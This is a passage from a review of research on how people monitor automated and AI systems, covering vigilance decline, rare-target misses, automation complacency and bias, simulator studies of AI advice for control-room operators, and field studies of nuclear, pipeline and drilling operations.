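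Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline in vigilance, according to *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate's (2025) review of 75 years of this research. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced both missed signals and the slowing of responses.

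The smooth curve in textbooks is a group average. Hemmerich and colleagues caution that individuals rarely follow it, so it is a poor guide to how long a particular operator can watch a screen.

A bigger problem with applying the clock test to drift is that a double jump is over in a moment, whereas a pump that runs too fast will still be running too fast the next day. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections do not decline over a watch when the signal stays in view. The vigilance decrement may therefore explain why an operator misses a brief flicker in a reading at the end of a night shift, but it is a weak explanation for wear that goes unnoticed for months.

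### Unseen signals and unreported signals

People may report fewer signals because they can no longer tell them from harmless events, or because they have become less willing to report when in doubt. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions under uncertainty, offers a way to separate these causes. It assumes that every event makes an impression of some strength on the observer. Signals make stronger impressions on average, but the two kinds of event overlap, and the observer reports a signal whenever the impression exceeds a personal criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

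d′ = z(share of signals reported) − z(share of harmless events reported)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. In an invented example, an observer starts by catching 80 per cent of the signals and wrongly reporting 10 per cent of the harmless events, so d′ = 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. An hour later, the same observer catches only 60 per cent. What has happened depends on the false reports:

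| Period | Signals reported | Harmless events reported | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |
| Later, if the criterion is stricter | 60% | 3% | 2.1 |
| Later, if sensitivity is lower | 60% | 10% | 1.5 |

An operator with a stricter criterion may have noticed something odd and kept quiet. A supervisor could encourage such an operator to speak up, but encouragement would do little for one who cannot see that anything is odd.

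Early experiments with this method gave conflicting results. In 1965 Broadbent and Gregory showed people a flash every 3.5 seconds, asked them to report slightly brighter ones, and found no fall in d′ during the watch. Jane Mackworth and Taylor asked people to detect brief pauses in the steady movement of a clock hand, and found that d′ fell.

In Parasuraman (1979), participants listened for 45 minutes to sounds that came 15 or 30 times a minute, with a signal once or twice a minute. Some had to detect a tone inside a burst of noise. Others heard only tones and had to detect a slightly louder one, which meant comparing each tone with their memory of the usual loudness. Correct and false reports both declined in all four groups, as they would if everyone became more reluctant to report. Sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from other sounds, fell only in the group that compared tones from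 memory at the faster rate.

That task is similar to spotting drift by eye, because an operator has to compare today's valve opening with a remembered one. But process screens in a control room change slowly, and Parasuraman found no loss of sensitivity at the slow rate.

In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity fell in most of the conditions, with a fairly large average effect size of 0.71. Thomson and colleagues later objected that such losses could be an artefact of easy tasks in which people make almost no false reports. For example, suppose an observer's reports fall from 80 to 60 per cent of the signals, while false reports fall from 1 in 1,000 harmless events to 1 in 8,500. Sensitivity is unchanged, but in a session with 200 harmless events the experimenter will probably count no false reports in either period and so calculate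 a loss of sensitivity that did not occur.

Thomson and colleagues asked people to report words for four-legged animals, the targets. For one group, they mixed in lures, words for creatures without four legs, to provoke more false reports. Their analysis of only the responses to targets and lures showed that people had become more reluctant to report words but no less able to tell targets from lures.

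Fraulini and colleagues disputed the argument and method of Thomson and colleagues. Klein and Feltmate partly agree with the criticism. They note that Thomson and colleagues leave out much of the older literature, and they consider it unwarranted to rule out a loss of sensitivity for all tasks. But Klein and Feltmate accept that very low rates of false reports, or lapses in which people stop responding altogether, can make sensitivity appear to fall when it has not. One recent experiment that varied the strength of the signals found a stricter criterion, more lapses and lower sensitivity. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, later studies with the same approach confirmed only the stricter criterion and the increase in lapses. Growing reluctance to report is thus the best-supported part of the decline, and whether sensitivity also falls probably depends on the task.

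### Boredom, depleted resources and expectation

Signal detection theory describes the decline without explaining it. Some psychologists favour an overload account, in which watching for faint signals is hard and uses up a limited mental resource that people cannot quickly replenish. They cite experiments in which harder tasks produced steeper declines, especially in people who had slept too little. Others favour an underload account, in which monotony bores people and their attention drifts to other thoughts. This account fits experiments in which people did worse on an undemanding task than when they had two tasks at once, and others in which a more engaging task improved performance.

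Neither account explains all the evidence. A resource that runs out and is slow to return doesn't easily explain why a telephone call can restore performance, and boredom alone doesn't explain why harder tasks can make the decline worse. Some researchers therefore expect people to do best at a moderate workload. One experiment found a marked decline at low and high loads and none at moderate loads, but Hemmerich and colleagues note that attempts to replicate this result have not always succeeded.

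Another explanation is that participants first expect signals to be fairly common, because an experimenter has asked them to look. As the watch goes on, they learn how rare the signals are and so report fewer. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this as a major cause of the stricter criterion.

If expectation is the main cause, we can learn little about experienced operators from the half-hour curve. Someone who has watched the same pumping station for ten years already knows that faults are rare, so they would be reluctant to report a doubtful reading even in the first minute of a shift, and a break would not change that.

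### Rare targets

Experiments on visual search test the effect of rarity more directly. People examine a still image for as long as they like, which resembles reading a trend display more than watching for a jump does. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools among other objects. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did, according to Fleck and Mitroff's summary of the result in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). In 2007 Wolfe and other colleagues found a similar effect with realistic X-rays of baggage.

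Fleck and Mitroff suspected that some of these misses were mistaken key presses. People who have answered "no" dozens of times in a row might press the "no" key again and realise a moment later that they had seen a tool. The researchers showed 20 young adults 1,400 images each, in sessions of about 80 minutes, and let half of the participants correct their previous answer.

| Search task | Missed when half the images held a target | Missed when targets were rare |
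|---|---|---|
| Tools, 2005 experiment | 7% | 30% (1 image in 100) |
| Baggage X-rays, 2007 experiment | 20% | 46% (1 image in 50) |
| Tools, no corrections allowed | 10% | 31% (1 image in 50) |
| Tools, corrections allowed | 4% | 10% (1 image in 50) |

Even after corrections, the miss rate rose from 4 to 10 per cent when targets were rare. The increase was not statistically significant, but each group had only ten people, who saw 20 rare targets each. That is too little data to support Fleck and Mitroff's conclusion that rarity does not raise the error rate when people can correct themselves. The experiment does show that many misses were hasty answers. Operators who silence a familiar alarm by reflex could make the same kind of slip, and would benefit from a way to reverse it.

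Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10 or 50 per cent of trials. They attribute most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering. Even these targets appeared far more often than the events that control room operators watch for.

People may miss most targets when the targets are much rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of forbidden item. Players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Some of the difference may be because players had few chances to learn what the rarest items looked like. Operators likewise have few chances to learn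 what a fault looks like if it occurs once in a career.

Training does not remove the effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that professional screeners miss rare targets too. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* explains that the screeners examined five sets of bags, of which only the fourth contained many threats. They detected more of the threats in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth set, when threats had become rare again. (This is the reasoning behind planting test faults in real work.)

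Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe studied the question in a hospital in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later examined all 100 cases in a session where half the images showed cancer. The miss rate in the clinic was 30 per cent, according to the trade-press article *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. In the later session, the radiologists missed a much smaller share of the same cancers.

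This is probably the best evidence that rarity affects experts, because the cases were identical and the doctors did the clinical readings as part of their normal work. But it comes from one hospital and 50 cancers, and doctors who know they are in a study may look harder. An earlier laboratory experiment with radiologists, which Fleck and Mitroff cite, found no significant effect of rarity on accuracy.

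### Not looking, and following wrong advice

In the search experiments, people look for the target without help. When an automated system also watches for faults, its users can fail in two further ways. Automation complacency is checking a system too little because it seems reliable. For example, operators at the pumping station might not open the graph of pump speed because the pressure alarm has always worked. Automation bias is a tendency to favour a system's advice over contradictory evidence. For example, an operator might accept a higher set point recommended by a learned controller although the flow meter suggests a burst main.

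In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared people monitoring an automated system of constant reliability with people monitoring one whose reliability varied. The first group caught far fewer failures. A plausible reason is that people keep checking a system that has recently failed. Other research has found that trust drops after a first failure and recovers slowly, and that a long run without failures makes people careless.

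Experience offers only limited protection against complacency. In a 2005 experiment, experienced air-traffic controllers worked in a realistic simulation with a device that warned of possible conflicts between aircraft several minutes in advance. Near the end, the device failed to flag one. Considerably fewer controllers noticed that conflict than when they had worked without the device. In a 1998 experiment, pilots with about 440 hours of flying caught more automation failures than people who were not pilots, but both groups showed signs of complacency.

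"Complacency" may be an unfair word for some of this behaviour. An operator with six displays has to divide attention between them, and it makes sense to look least often at the one that has never been wrong. If she checks it every ten minutes, she can behave reasonably and still miss a failure that lasts five minutes. An experimenter who finds a low detection rate therefore has to work out how much checking the risk warranted before concluding that the operator checked too little.

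In an experiment on automation bias, also with pilots, researchers issued a false automated alert to shut down an engine, and every pilot who received it did so. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would not shut down an engine on such an alert and would only reduce its power to idle. Asking operators how they would respond to a wrong recommendation is therefore a poor substitute for testing them.

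However, automation bias was the less common failure in another aviation study, where people overlooked 55 per cent of the problems that the automation failed to announce but never followed a wrong instruction. Which failure is more common presumably depends on how easily people can check the advice and how urgent it seems.

Adding a second person does not necessarily improve monitoring. Two operators who watch the same screen and trust the same alarm can miss the same problem. Teams responded no better than individuals to irregularities that automated devices had failed to detect, and a second crew member in the cockpit did not reduce automation bias.

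### People who oversee AI outputs

Experiments on AI advice usually show people one case at a time, such as a medical scan, with a computer's answer. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues did a meta-analysis of many such experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. The losses were in tasks that required a decision. When people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination tended to do better than either.

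An overseer can correct some of an AI system's errors and still lower overall performance. Suppose the system gives 95 right answers out of 100. The overseer corrects three of the five errors but also overrides four right answers, leaving 94 right. The oversight may still be worthwhile if an uncorrected error could flood a town and an unnecessary override loses ten minutes of pumping. Doing better than the AI on average is a demanding test, but not quite the right one for safety, because it ignores how serious each error is.

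In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe three increasingly demanding aims for oversight: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and achieving better results together than either the person or the system would alone. They cite experiments by Rieger and colleagues (2025), among others, as evidence that overseers miss wrong outputs and can introduce errors of their own. In their view, error detection depends on whether the error is detectable, whether the overseer can recognise it, and whether they have an intervention that works.

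Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores, which designers often hope will help, made a reliable difference on average. Results vary between experiments. In one, people who learned how a decision aid reasoned adjusted their reliance on it and showed less automation bias. In another, more detail on the screen made users less cautious and so more likely to accept wrong advice. A confidence score can also cause automation bias if people accept a wrong answer because its score is high. Gaube and colleagues still suggest that explanations and information about uncertainty may be prerequisites for effective oversight, though the experiments so far offer only modest support for this.

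A confidence score could mislead operators when a learned controller has drifted. After the watering ban, the water utility's model might still predict high demand on a hot day with high confidence. An explanation showing that the forecast was based on temperature would be more useful, because the operator knows about the ban.

These experiments mostly leave out the slower review, over days or weeks, in which Gaube and colleagues include detecting model drift. A participant who judges one scan after another doesn't learn whether the system performed better months earlier.

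### Whether the results apply to control rooms

A plant manager could object that these experiments give students artificial tasks for an hour or two, with nothing at stake and faults every few minutes. Operators are trained, know the plant, and have alarms and colleagues.

The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that laboratory experiments produce the vigilance decrement by forcing people to keep a watch they would not choose to keep. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that similar declines appear in realistic studies of automated driving and in surveillance and military monitoring. But they also cite a study that found no fall in sensitivity over time among mammogram readers, whose misses have serious consequences. The decline may therefore be weaker in people who care about the result.

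The objection to using students as participants is weaker for the effects of rarity and complacency, because airport screeners, radiologists, pilots and air-traffic controllers all showed one or the other, although none of these groups runs pumping stations. Fleck and Mitroff point out that even airport screening differs from their task in its images, responses and searchers' motivation.

Faults are more frequent in laboratory experiments than in real control rooms. Even in the rare-target part of Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, a tool appeared about every three minutes. Defenders of the laboratory work can argue that if people miss more as targets become rarer, laboratory miss rates could understate the problem in a control room. This argument is strongest for faults that an operator has to find by looking. It is weaker where an alarm signals the fault, or where a deviation stays on the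 screen for weeks and several shifts have a chance to notice it.

Laboratories cannot close the gap by making their faults as rare as real ones. If a fault occurred in 1 of every 10,000 hours, as in the example of the unreliable monitor, a participant working full-time would encounter one about every five or six years. At that rate, the participant would need more than a century to see 20 rare targets, the number each of Fleck and Mitroff's participants saw.

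## Experiments in control-room simulators

Like laboratory tasks, simulators cannot make faults as rare as they are at work, but they make the rest of the job more realistic. A computer model of a plant drives the displays, so an alarm has a simulated physical cause and a badly set valve has consequences a few minutes later. Experimenters can also present the same fault to two groups and give only one of them an aid.

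Researchers at Politecnico di Torino, Technological University Dublin and other institutions have used such a simulator to test whether AI advice helps operators. Their papers draw largely on the same sessions, so the findings do not independently confirm each other.

### Three faults in a formaldehyde plant

The simulated plant makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. It has 80 alarms, and the simulator adds nuisance alarms that need no response. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, describe 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering with a few university staff. Each had an hour of training, followed by an hour for three faults:

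1. The automatic pressure control on the methanol tank fails. Nitrogen stops flowing in and the pressure falls, which can let in air and create a flammable mixture. The participant has to switch the nitrogen valve to manual and set the flow.
2. The nitrogen supply itself fails. This looks like the first fault, but adjusting the valve doesn't help. The participant has to switch to a backup supply and, because it starts slowly, reduce the pump's power in the meantime.
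3. A temperature control fails in the heat-recovery section, and so does the manual adjustment. The participant has to call a supervisor, who sends someone to the equipment. Until the repair is done, the participant has to keep the reactor from overheating while many other alarms sound.

The experiment had four groups. The first had paper procedures and an alarm list that was not ranked by priority. The second had paper procedures and a ranked alarm list. The third had ranked alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had the same plus AI advice. Comparing the last two groups therefore shows the effect of the AI advice.

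Moving the procedures from paper to the screen did not clearly help on its own. *Human Factors in Alarm Response Procedures*, a comparison with 46 participants, found that participants were slightly more aware of the situation with paper procedures and also preferred them. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, by Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, the group with ranked alarms and paper procedures rated its procedures slightly higher than the other groups rated theirs.

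### How the AI found a fault and chose its advice

The AI system appeared as a box on the support screen. It displayed the suspected fault, its possible consequences and the recommended actions. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, explain that it rests on a model of probabilities and costs, which they built mainly from the plant's physical equations. The model looks for readings that do not belong together. For two readings a and b, the measure is:

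conflict = log( P(a) × P(b) / P(a and b) )

Suppose automatic mode is on 90 per cent of the time and the nitrogen flow is low 10 per cent of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide 9 per cent of the time. If they coincide only 1 per cent of the time, the conflict is log 9. Because this is above zero, the system looks for a fault that would explain the combination.

It then forecasts the plant's state minute by minute for the next ten minutes and picks the actions with the best expected result. For the first fault, it recommended manual mode and a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. A second component, trained by reinforcement learning, narrowed the flow to 5.6. If that value had fallen outside the range, the participant would have seen only the range.

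At first the AI misdiagnosed the second fault as well. It attributed the fault to the control valve, because a failed valve and a failed supply both produce a low flow. Ten seconds later the conflict remained, and the AI changed its diagnosis to the supply. This is a mild case of one fault masking another, since the model already included the correct explanation and a second check was enough to find it. If a plant had a fault that nobody had put in the model, its operator would not get this correction.

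### Faster responses but similar outcomes

Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared 21 participants who had AI advice with 21 who did not. "Reaction" is the time until the participant's first control action, such as switching the valve to manual, and "response" is the time until the participant makes the adjustment that the fault calls for. The paper gives no unit for these times, but they must be in seconds, because a scenario lasted 15 to 18 minutes.

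| Fault and measure | Without AI, mean (standard deviation) | With AI, mean (standard deviation) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, reaction | 276 (46) | 107 (131) | Yes |
| 1, response | 339 (150) | 259 (170) | No |
| 2, reaction | 267 (80) | 63 (84) | Yes |
| 2, response | 361 (103) | 155 (169) | Yes |
| 3, reaction | 190 (117) | 117 (56) | No |
| 3, response | 788 (208) | 680 (226) | No |

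The gains on the first two faults are large, but part of them probably came from earlier notice rather than quicker thinking. The AI could display a fault before any alarm sounded, while the other group had to wait for the alarm or spot the falling pressure.

In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) recorded whether each run ended safely or with air in the tank, a plant shutdown or an overheated reactor. Averaged over the scenarios, the results were nearly the same for both groups. People who needed four or five minutes to react to the first two faults evidently still had enough time in many runs, so the seconds saved did not improve safety much here, though they might in a plant that deteriorates faster.

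The AI helped least when the alarm load was highest. During the third fault, accuracy fell and perceived workload rose in the group with AI. The recommended temperature of the reactor's cooling water kept swinging, and following it would have required constant, abrupt adjustments while operators also had other alarms to attend to. Abbas and colleagues suggest either letting the system act by itself in such moments or letting people handle them without trying to follow its recommendations exactly, but the experiment tested neither option.

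### Workload and awareness

Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the AI reduced workload, but their evidence is weak. Participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on mental demand, time pressure, effort and similar burdens. The groups did not differ on the overall index or on five of its six parts. The group with AI reported less frustration, but one difference of that size among seven comparisons could easily be due to chance.

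A later analysis offers better support. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) examined measurements from 41 participants, again mostly students, adjusted for each person's baseline. Pupils were 5 to 9 per cent smaller in the group with AI, depending on the scenario, a statistically significant difference. Pulse, skin temperature and sweating did not differ significantly. Pupils widen with mental effort, so the result suggests that the task was easier with AI. But pupils are also smaller when people are less engaged, and Abbas and colleagues raise this as a possible explanation. Lower effort benefits an operator monitoring a plant only if attention has not dropped as well.

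The results on awareness point towards such a drop. The two groups rated their own awareness about equally in a questionnaire after each scenario. But when observers questioned participants during the scenario about what was happening, the group with AI scored significantly lower overall and on two of the three parts. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people who work through a procedure take longer but understand the situation better. Abbas and colleagues claim in their abstract that awareness increased with AI, but the comparison in their paper contradicts this.

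The comparison is flawed, though, because the observers asked the group with AI some different questions. Amazu and colleagues report that the observers asked most participants which alarm to check first and why, usually around the sixth minute. They instead asked the group with AI about the AI's suggestion, sometimes as early as the second minute, when there was less to know. The second question also differed, and only the third, about what would change in the plant after the participant's action, was the same for everyone. The group with AI also did worse on the part of the score that seems to match this third question, so a real loss of awareness is likely, but its size is uncertain.

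Over-reliance may not be the whole explanation either, because participants who kept closer to the recommended values tended to score higher on awareness. Perhaps the more attentive participants were better at both.

### Errors and unused advice

Many participants in the fourth group made little use of the AI. Several did not notice its suggestions at first. Others preferred the on-screen procedures and turned to the AI only when time was running out. Some tried to follow both, thought they contradicted each other, and gave up on the AI. Some of those who followed the AI's suggestions skipped crucial steps.

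Abbas and colleagues used eye-tracking glasses to study a few participants more closely. Those who knew the industry better tended to prefer the procedures, while those with the least experience relied on the AI. One participant ignored the AI and failed to control the fault, but afterwards rated the AI as more trustworthy than did a participant who had followed it. These are single cases, but they should make us wary of using trust questionnaires to predict what operators will do.

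During the third fault, the supervisor told participants to focus only on the reactor alarm, but none of them did. Amazu and colleagues attribute this to the number of other alarms on the screen. This was a mistake under the experiment's rules, but it is hard for someone who has known the plant for an hour to ignore a dozen active alarms on one person's word. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a display window, because both buttons were blue.

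Amazu and colleagues recommend that operators rely on their own judgment first and see AI suggestions only on request. This could protect operators' awareness, but it would lose much of the AI's speed advantage, which came from suggestions that appeared before operators knew to ask. Mietkiewicz and colleagues propose a more workable division, in which operators use AI advice when time is short and follow the ordinary procedures otherwise.

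### Measuring the time to take over

Takeover time runs from when an operator needs to intervene until the operator completes a specified action. Experimenters choose both the starting point and the action. Timing from the alarm instead of the fault excludes the detection delay. It also does not work for testing an aid that warns operators before the alarm, because some will take over before timing starts.

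The end point of the measurement matters even more. During the third fault, participants without AI took their first control action after about three minutes on average but completed their response only after thirteen. If timing stops at the first action, the study reports a quick takeover even though the operator needs about ten more minutes to deal with the problem.

Experimenters usually report the mean reaction time, which can hide the slowest people, who matter most. For the first fault, the mean reaction time with AI was 107 seconds and the standard deviation was 131. Times cannot be negative, so a standard deviation larger than the mean implies that a few people were far slower than the rest. For example, the mean and standard deviation would have these values if 19 people reacted after 66 seconds and two after 500.

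Suppose the tank becomes dangerous after 400 seconds. In that example, two of the 21 people with AI would be too late. Everyone without AI would probably be in time, because that group had a mean of 276 seconds and a standard deviation of 46, which puts 400 seconds 2.7 standard deviations above its mean. The group without AI would then be safer, even though it was slower on average. The actual times may have been spread differently, but the published averages are consistent with this example.

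A better report would give the share of participants who had not acted by a stated deadline and the number who had not acted when the session ended. Those participants have no takeover time, so leaving them out makes the average takeover time look better as more people fail to act.

Small groups provide little evidence about rare failures. If all 21 people in a group meet the deadline, the true failure rate could still be as high as 13 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). Showing that it is below 1 per cent would take about 300 people with no failures.

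Another approach is to identify the slow cases as they happen. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) used logs of participants' on-screen actions from a formaldehyde-plant experiment with four set-ups, and found some measures that help predict how participants would respond to an alarm. Abbas and colleagues trained a statistical model on similar logs and report that it predicted failure during the third fault with 95.8 per cent accuracy, often well in advance. They identified the model's "failure" state by comparing its output with the participants known to have failed, so the accuracy still needs to be confirmed on new people. They suggest that such a model could alert a supervisor, but note that passing on information about an operator's state raises an ethical problem.

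### Experiments with professionals and with failed automation

Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's recommendations as ideal and designed the scenarios around them, so the plant experiment cannot show what happens when the advice is wrong. Lower awareness did little harm under those conditions, but it would matter more if the AI diagnosed the wrong fault and nobody knew enough about the plant to object.

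The 2005 air-traffic experiment described in the previous section did include such a failure, when the warning device missed a conflict between two aircraft. It provides stronger evidence about automation complacency than anything from the formaldehyde plant, because the participants were experienced air-traffic controllers and the automation failed without notice. However, such a test yields little data, because trust drops after a first failure and each person can provide only one fair trial.

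Studies of nuclear control rooms have also used students. Abbas and colleagues summarise an experiment by Hsieh and colleagues (2012) in which 32 graduate students had to identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. With a support system, they made 25 per cent fewer errors and took 25 per cent less time to decide. In another simulator study, Kang and Lee (2022) report that their system for the first minutes of an emergency cut the number of tasks by 95 per cent. Mietkiewicz and colleagues note that neither study measured awareness, so both could have missed the main drawback found in the formaldehyde plant.

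Leyli-abadi and colleagues, who work on the European project AI4REALNET, propose a design for an AI assistant for grid, railway and air traffic operators that future experiments could test. The assistant should make its advice understandable, let operators explore alternatives, require them to contribute to the solution, and show them patterns in their own decisions. Requiring operators to contribute would work against passive acceptance but make the process somewhat slower. The researchers also want continuous monitoring of the AI's behaviour, and they describe a proposal by Marot and colleagues for an AI agent that warns grid operators in advance when it has low confidence in its actions.

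The paper proposes a design and demonstrates the framework by applying it to an existing one, but does not measure how quickly or accurately operators would work with it. The low-confidence warning in particular needs a test with a drifted model, because such a model's confidence may still be high.

### What a simulator session leaves out

Simulator experiments reveal problems that a search for tools among other objects could not. The problems with the blue shutdown button, the ignored supervisor and the conflict between procedure and AI advice all arose because participants had several things to do at once, on screens that resembled real ones. Measuring only detection rates would have missed these problems. The researchers could also compare groups directly because each group faced the same faults, which is hard to do with incidents at work.

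People in a simulator know that something will go wrong. Participants in the simulated formaldehyde plant had just spent an hour learning to handle faults, and then they faced three in an hour. Observers also drew their attention to the alarms by asking which one to check first. The participants therefore probably reacted faster than they would on an uneventful night shift. Experienced operators, however, could be faster than these students because they know their plant. These two effects work in opposite directions, so nobody can turn the 276 seconds measured in the simulator into an estimate for a real control room.

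Slow drift is harder still to reproduce. The fouled cooling valve in the earlier example opened from 50 to 96 per cent over two years. If an experimenter compresses this into an hour, the valve moves by almost a percentage point every minute, and anyone who glances at the trend will see it. A session could instead begin with the valve at 90 per cent. This would test whether participants recognise the problem when they look at it, but not whether they would have come to regard 90 per cent as normal after months of small changes.

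Abbas and colleagues hope to eventually replace participants with a "human digital twin", a computer model of an operator. They cite an early version by Balaji and colleagues (2023), which largely matched the behaviour of 11 people handling a process disturbance. Such a model could be run through a simulated year without rest. But its builders would have to decide how the simulated operator's expectations change over that year, and no experiment with people has lasted long enough to provide that information.

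## How operators review automated systems at work

Field studies can observe operators who have run the same plant for years, an experience that simulator experiments are too short to reproduce. *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant than meets the eye* (Mumaw, Roth and colleagues, 2000) reports on visits to two nuclear power plants to study how operators monitor a plant in normal operation, when no emergency directs their attention. *Operator monitoring during normal operations* (1997), apparently an earlier paper on the same fieldwork, reports that the researchers observed and interviewed 27 operators for more than 200 hours in total.

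The researchers concluded that normal operation is closer to problem-solving than to the vigilance task many people had assumed it was. An operator in the clock test watches for a faint signal, a double jump of the clock hand, against a quiet background. In these control rooms, readings kept changing for reasons that did not matter, and the operators had to work out which changes to pursue.

To make this easier, the operators adjusted displays to remove meaningless changes and make important readings stand out, compared readings with each other, and set temporary alarms. For example, an operator filling a tank can set an alarm just below the target level and do something else until it sounds. In *'Finishing the Interface Design'*, a talk on the study, Roth explains that the title refers to operators completing a design that did not yet meet their needs.

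Experienced operators do far more than wait for alarms, which helps oversight, but they may still miss slow drift. They look where their knowledge of the plant gives them a reason to look, and a valve that opens two points further each month doesn't provide one. Their habit of filtering out small, meaningless changes could also filter out the drift.

### Newer control rooms

The two plants, both in Canada, relied mostly on hard-wired instruments. In *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?*, Vicente, Roth and Mumaw (2001) repeated the study in a newer, computer-based control room, observing 11 operators for about 88 hours. These operators used many of the same strategies but carried them out differently.

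*More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations*, another paper on those 88 hours, concludes that operators in computer-based control rooms need to know more about the interface itself. On a hard-wired panel, each gauge has its own place and operators have to add whatever the designers left out, while on a computer they have to narrow many possible displays down to the few that suit the situation. An operator walking past a wall of gauges might happen to see that a needle has moved since last winter, but an operator using a computer would have to call up the right trend over a long enough period, and so would already need to suspect something.

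The paper also reports that operators adjust their workload to keep it manageable. On a busy day, one of the first tasks they drop is presumably browsing trends that have always looked normal.

### What investigators learned about pipeline control rooms

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates pipeline accidents in the United States, adopted its study of control rooms, *Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA) in Liquid Pipelines*, in 2005. Several accidents in which leaks went undetected, although SCADA had shown signs of them, had prompted the study. It drew on 13 accidents, a survey answered by 87 per cent of the targeted control centres, and visits to 12 companies, where investigators interviewed 69 people, including operators, supervisors and managers of SCADA systems. In 10 of the 13 accidents, some aspect of SCADA had made the outcome worse. The main problem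 was the delay between recognising a leak and starting to limit it.

Many of the displays had basic faults, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2005). Some had poor contrast, too many colours or too much clutter, and some were hard for colour-blind operators to read. One company showed the volumes entering and leaving a section of pipe on a single display, which let its operators identify leaks quickly. With separate displays, an operator has to remember one number while looking for the other, and can easily miss a small difference between them.

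Operators relied heavily on alarms. When asked what mattered most in SCADA for preventing incidents, 9 of 12 operators mentioned them. More than a quarter of the companies did not rank alarms by priority, and 26 of 78 control centres had no plan for reviewing them. At one site, the alarm labels were codes that helped the SCADA manager diagnose software problems but did little to explain problems on the pipeline.

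The 1996 pipeline accident at Gramercy, Louisiana, shows how much the timing of an alarm can matter. An alarm indicated that more liquid was entering the line than leaving it, but it came 11 seconds after one alarm and 4 seconds before another, and the operator misinterpreted it without reading it fully. An hour later, the same kind of alarm appeared by itself, and he understood it and reacted. He also said that he always saw certain leak alarms when he adjusted that part of the line.

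The company later reviewed its leak alarms and cut them from between 150 and 200 a day to 60, or about 30 in every 12-hour shift. Few of these can have signaled real leaks, so the operators still had good reason to doubt each one.

Companies trained operators mainly on the job, which made them proficient at routine work but gave them little practice with leaks. Only 23 of 91 control centres had simulators. Training coordinators said operators found leak-detection tools and trend screens hardest to understand. This may be the most important finding for drift, because a slow change would be visible on a trend screen, and an operator who finds that screen confusing is unlikely to check it without a reason.

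### Tiredness

Of the 18 operators the NTSB asked about working conditions, 8 said their schedule was what they disliked most about the job, and 10 complained of night shifts or too little sleep. Operators at 11 of the 12 companies usually worked rotating 12-hour shifts. One company had an operator at the desk only during business hours. At other times, SCADA alerted a receptionist or an answering service, who told the operator on call. This after-hours arrangement can catch only deviations that someone has set an alarm for.

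The NTSB cites a 1999 study of petrochemical workers who rated their own alertness on a ten-point scale. On night shifts, the average rating fell from 8.1 in the second hour to 5.1 in the tenth, while workers on day shifts stayed alert throughout. How often tiredness contributes to accidents is much less clear. The federal pipeline regulator searched its accident database and announced that fatigue was not a factor, but the database did not include work schedules.

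Jensen (2015) reports in *Field study confirms the belief that keeping busy helps control room operators* that operators at a nuclear plant who kept busy stayed more alert at night. This fits the laboratory evidence that boredom reduces attention. Reviewing several months of trends would be a sensible way to keep busy, provided the operators had been taught to read them.

### Automated drilling

Automation is harder to supervise in an oil well than in a pipeline because crews cannot measure much of what happens underground. In 2026 Havtil, the Norwegian regulator for the ocean industries, presented research on this problem by Rodica Mihai and co-authors at the research institute NORCE. Their article uses three "what if" scenarios rather than observations of crews, so it can show how oversight might fail but not how often.

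In the first scenario, an autonomous drilling system makes decisions from uncertain data. The drillers cannot see how uncertain the data are, so they struggle to intervene in time. In the second, an operator supervises an AI system for managed pressure drilling, which keeps the pressure in the well within limits. The screen does not show clearly what the system bases its decisions on, and the operator loses track of the situation. In the third, a planning tool built on a language model makes a mistake in a plan, and people who don't know the tool's limitations use the plan anyway.

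Mihai proposes giving people different information according to their role. Operators need to see what the system is doing and how uncertain it is, while supervisors need to understand the limits of its competence. Neither group should get more information than it can use.

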